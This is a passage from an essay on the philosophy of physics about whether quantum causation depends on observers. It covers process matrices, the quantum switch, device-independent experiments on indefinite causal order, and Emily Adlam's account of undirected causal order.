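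*Bell's theorem and the measurement problem* (Cavalcanti 2016) bears more directly on whether causation depends on observers. Cavalcanti welcomes quantum theories of causation because they ease the conflict with relativity, but he notes that they all rely on distinctions like the one between "controllables" and "uncontrollables". Bell would have objected, because he thought that a fundamental theory shouldn't mention what people can do. He met the rule against faster-than-light signals with the question "Who do we think we are?" Cavalcanti doesn't reject the agent-centred terms, but he thinks physicists should work out why they seem necessary. A follower of Woodward could reply that "controllable" need not refer to people, since a meteorite can intervene on the surface of the Moon. But this reply still relies on a distinction between what acts on a system and what responds to it, and that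 distinction isn't in the equations.

### Events without a definite order

The causal models of Alice's and Bob's photons assume there is a fact about which events could influence which. In *Quantum correlations with no causal order*, Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner (2011) asked what could happen without such a fact. Their test is a different game, in which Alice and Bob each open their own laboratory once to let in a physical system, act on it, and send it out. Alice tosses a coin to get a bit a, 0 or 1, and Bob tosses one to get a bit b. Bob tosses a second coin to decide whether Alice has to guess b or he has to guess a.

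If Alice acts first, she can send her bit to Bob in the outgoing system. He will always be right when it is his turn to guess, but she will be right only half the time when it is hers. Their average success is

½ × (1 + ½) = ¾

The result is the same if Bob acts first, and deciding the order by chance doesn't improve it.

Oreshkov and his colleagues then dropped the assumption that one laboratory comes before the other. They kept only the requirement that quantum mechanics is correct inside each laboratory. The probability that Alice gets result i and Bob gets result j then has the form

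P(i, j) = Tr[W (Mᵢ ⊗ Nⱼ)]

The matrices Mᵢ and Nⱼ represent what each player does and sees, ⊗ combines them into one larger matrix, and Tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. The *process matrix* W represents everything that connects the two laboratories. It can be any matrix that makes the probabilities non-negative and add up to 1, whatever Alice and Bob do.

This condition rules out paradoxes. Adlam gives the example of a laboratory whose output travels back in time and becomes its own input. If someone inside changed 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, the bit would have to be both at once. No process matrix allows this. But some matrices that meet the condition don't correspond to any order of the two laboratories, or to any random mixture of orders. With one of these, Alice and Bob could win with probability (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.85, the same as in the photon game.

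Nobody knows how to build such a process. According to Adlam, every process physicists have carried out so far obeys the limit of ¾, unless they discard some results. Oreshkov and colleagues also showed that a definite order always returns in a classical limit, so even if such processes exist, we should not expect to notice them in everyday life.

### The quantum switch

Physicists have built a weaker device, the *quantum switch*. A photon passes through two stations, P and Q, in an order determined by a two-state quantum system called the control. If the control is in state 0, the photon visits P and then Q, and if it is in state 1, the photon visits Q and then P. Physicists can also put the control into a *superposition*, a quantum combination of both states, and then the theory doesn't assign the photon either order.

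The switch can't win the guessing game more than three-quarters of the time, so early experiments relied on the physicists' description of their equipment. Tein van der Lugt, Jonathan Barrett and Giulio Chiribella found a test that doesn't need this description. They entangle the control with a second photon, which goes to Bob in a distant laboratory. A third person, Charlie, measures the control after it leaves the switch. The test combines two games.

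In the first game, Bob's result has to match the order of the stations. P and Q each try to send a bit to the other by setting the photon's polarisation. When Bob gets 0, P's bit should reach Q, and when he gets 1, Q's bit should reach P. In the second game, Bob and Charlie play the photon game described earlier. If one of the two orders really holds on every run and Bob's result always matches it, then the order is a hidden fact that fixes his result for the setting he uses in the first game, which restores the 75% limit in the second. Even if the matching is imperfect, the total score can't exceed 1 + ¾, or 1.75, as long as one order holds on each run. Quantum mechanics predicts about 1.854.

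Three experiments with photons have exceeded the limit. Richter, Antesberger and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Experimental Device-Independent Verification of Indefinite Causal Order*, measured 1.8328 in Vienna, 18 standard deviations above the limit. But the test requires Bob to be out of reach of the other parties, and he was not, because the signal from his detector controlled the timing of the switch. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental device-independent certification of indefinite causal order*, put Bob and Charlie 20 metres apart and chose their settings at random, too late for light to carry the choice from one to the other. They measured 1.8090, which is 24 standard deviations above the limit, though they had to assume the detected photons were a fair sample. *Experimental violation of a Bell-like inequality for causal order* (2025) reports a result 5.7 standard deviations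 above the limit, with fast operations inside the switch.

These results are compatible with a definite order because, as Qu and colleagues explain, the limit of 1.75 also relies on relativistic causality and the free choice of settings. A supporter of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, who already accepts faster-than-light influences, can say that the stations have a definite order on every run. In all these experiments, the stations' settings have to be in place early, but physicists can't read the stations' results until the photon has left the switch, because any earlier record would reveal the order and destroy the superposition. Qu and colleagues expect every foreseeable experiment to have this limitation.

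### Indefinite order or a simulation of it?

Critics argue that the switch would not show an indefinite causal order even in a perfect experiment. Adlam reviews two objections by Jean-Philippe MacLean and colleagues. One is that the two orders don't contain the same events. In the Vienna switch, for example, the photon is in a superposition of arriving early, when it visits P and then Q, and arriving about 150 nanoseconds later, when it visits Q and then P. The visit to P happens at a different time in each case, so the two visits seem to be different events. The other objection is that the causal structure is the same in both cases, since the control influences what happens at both stations.

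V. Vilasini and Renato Renner generalised the first point by showing that any process in an ordinary spacetime without faster-than-light signals has a more detailed description in which the causal order is fixed. For the Vienna switch, that description treats the early and late visits to each station as separate events. Vilasini and Renner conclude that only an experiment in which spacetime itself is in a superposition could show an indefinite order in the strong sense, and that the switch at most simulates one.

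Adlam thinks the critics go too far when they say that the two orders have nothing in common. If each order involved its own separate copies of P and Q, the photon would behave differently than it does in a switch. The results match those of a photon that visits the same two devices in different orders. This seems right about the devices, but whether passing through a door at noon would be the same event as passing through it at one o'clock depends on how one counts events. Both sides can accept the measurements. If relativistic causality and free choice hold, the experiments show that the photon doesn't follow only one of the two routes on each run, but they don't show that early and late visits lack a definite order in time.

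### A ladder without a top

Adlam's reply to the second objection is that the physicists who proposed the switch don't seem to have claimed that it combines different causal structures, only different causal orders. She distinguishes causal order from cause and effect in the everyday sense, which she calls "strong causation". Causal order requires only that the steps of a process have a definite sequence, which need not have a direction. For example, neither end of a perfectly symmetrical ladder is the top, but each rung has the same neighbours whichever end one starts from.

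The same is true of a photon's path. "Source, P, Q, detector" and "source, Q, P, detector" are different arrangements, whether read from the source or from the detector. A physicist can also describe the first sequence backwards, starting at the detector and undoing Q and then P, and the basic equations apply equally well to both descriptions. So the switch puts two undirected sequences into superposition.

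In the tests with Bob, Adlam treats the physical relation between the bit at P and the reading at Q as symmetrical. If the channel is perfect, the two always match, and one could calculate either from the other. The direction of influence, from bit to reading, appears when we treat the bit as an input and the reading as an output, which is natural because the experimenter can control the bit but not the reading.

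A perspectivalist who accepts this account has to say that the agent's standpoint contributes only a choice between two directions, and that everything else about the order is already there. If causes were just pairs of connected events with a direction chosen for each pair, people could choose directions that formed loops. A ladder-like order allows only two consistent choices, because fixing the direction of one step fixes all the rest. Adlam allows that the order itself could count as a kind of fundamental causation without direction, as Alyssa Ney suggests, or as a non-causal basis for causation.

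Alice's and Bob's entangled photons have even less structure than this. Causal order matters only where signals are possible, and neither player can signal to the other, so nothing determines whose measurement comes first. Adlam concludes that we should not expect a causal model of the correlations between the photons, and that the cancellation Wood and Spekkens discovered results from trying to force one on them. She instead explains the correlations by laws that connect distant events symmetrically, much as one of Maxwell's equations connects electric and magnetic fields at the same moment without making either the cause of the other.

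The argument works for the link between the two measurements, but not for the whole experiment. Someone at the source can signal to both laboratories by changing the photons' state, so the source and each measurement do have an order. Supporters of quantum causal models rely on these two connections, so they can agree that no arrow runs between Alice and Bob and still call the source a common cause.

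Adlam also argues against the idea that directed causes lie hidden beneath quantum mechanics. If they exist, they give rise to laws without a direction, and the direction of everyday causation then emerges from those laws for some other reason, such as the rise of entropy. It would be a strange coincidence if the world had two unrelated kinds of directed causation, and the everyday kind would be no evidence for the hidden kind. Maudlin would deny that the two are unrelated, since he thinks production explains why initial conditions look random and final ones don't. Theories in which quantum states collapse at random may have laws with a direction, but the experiments with entangled photons and quantum switches do not test whether such collapses occur.
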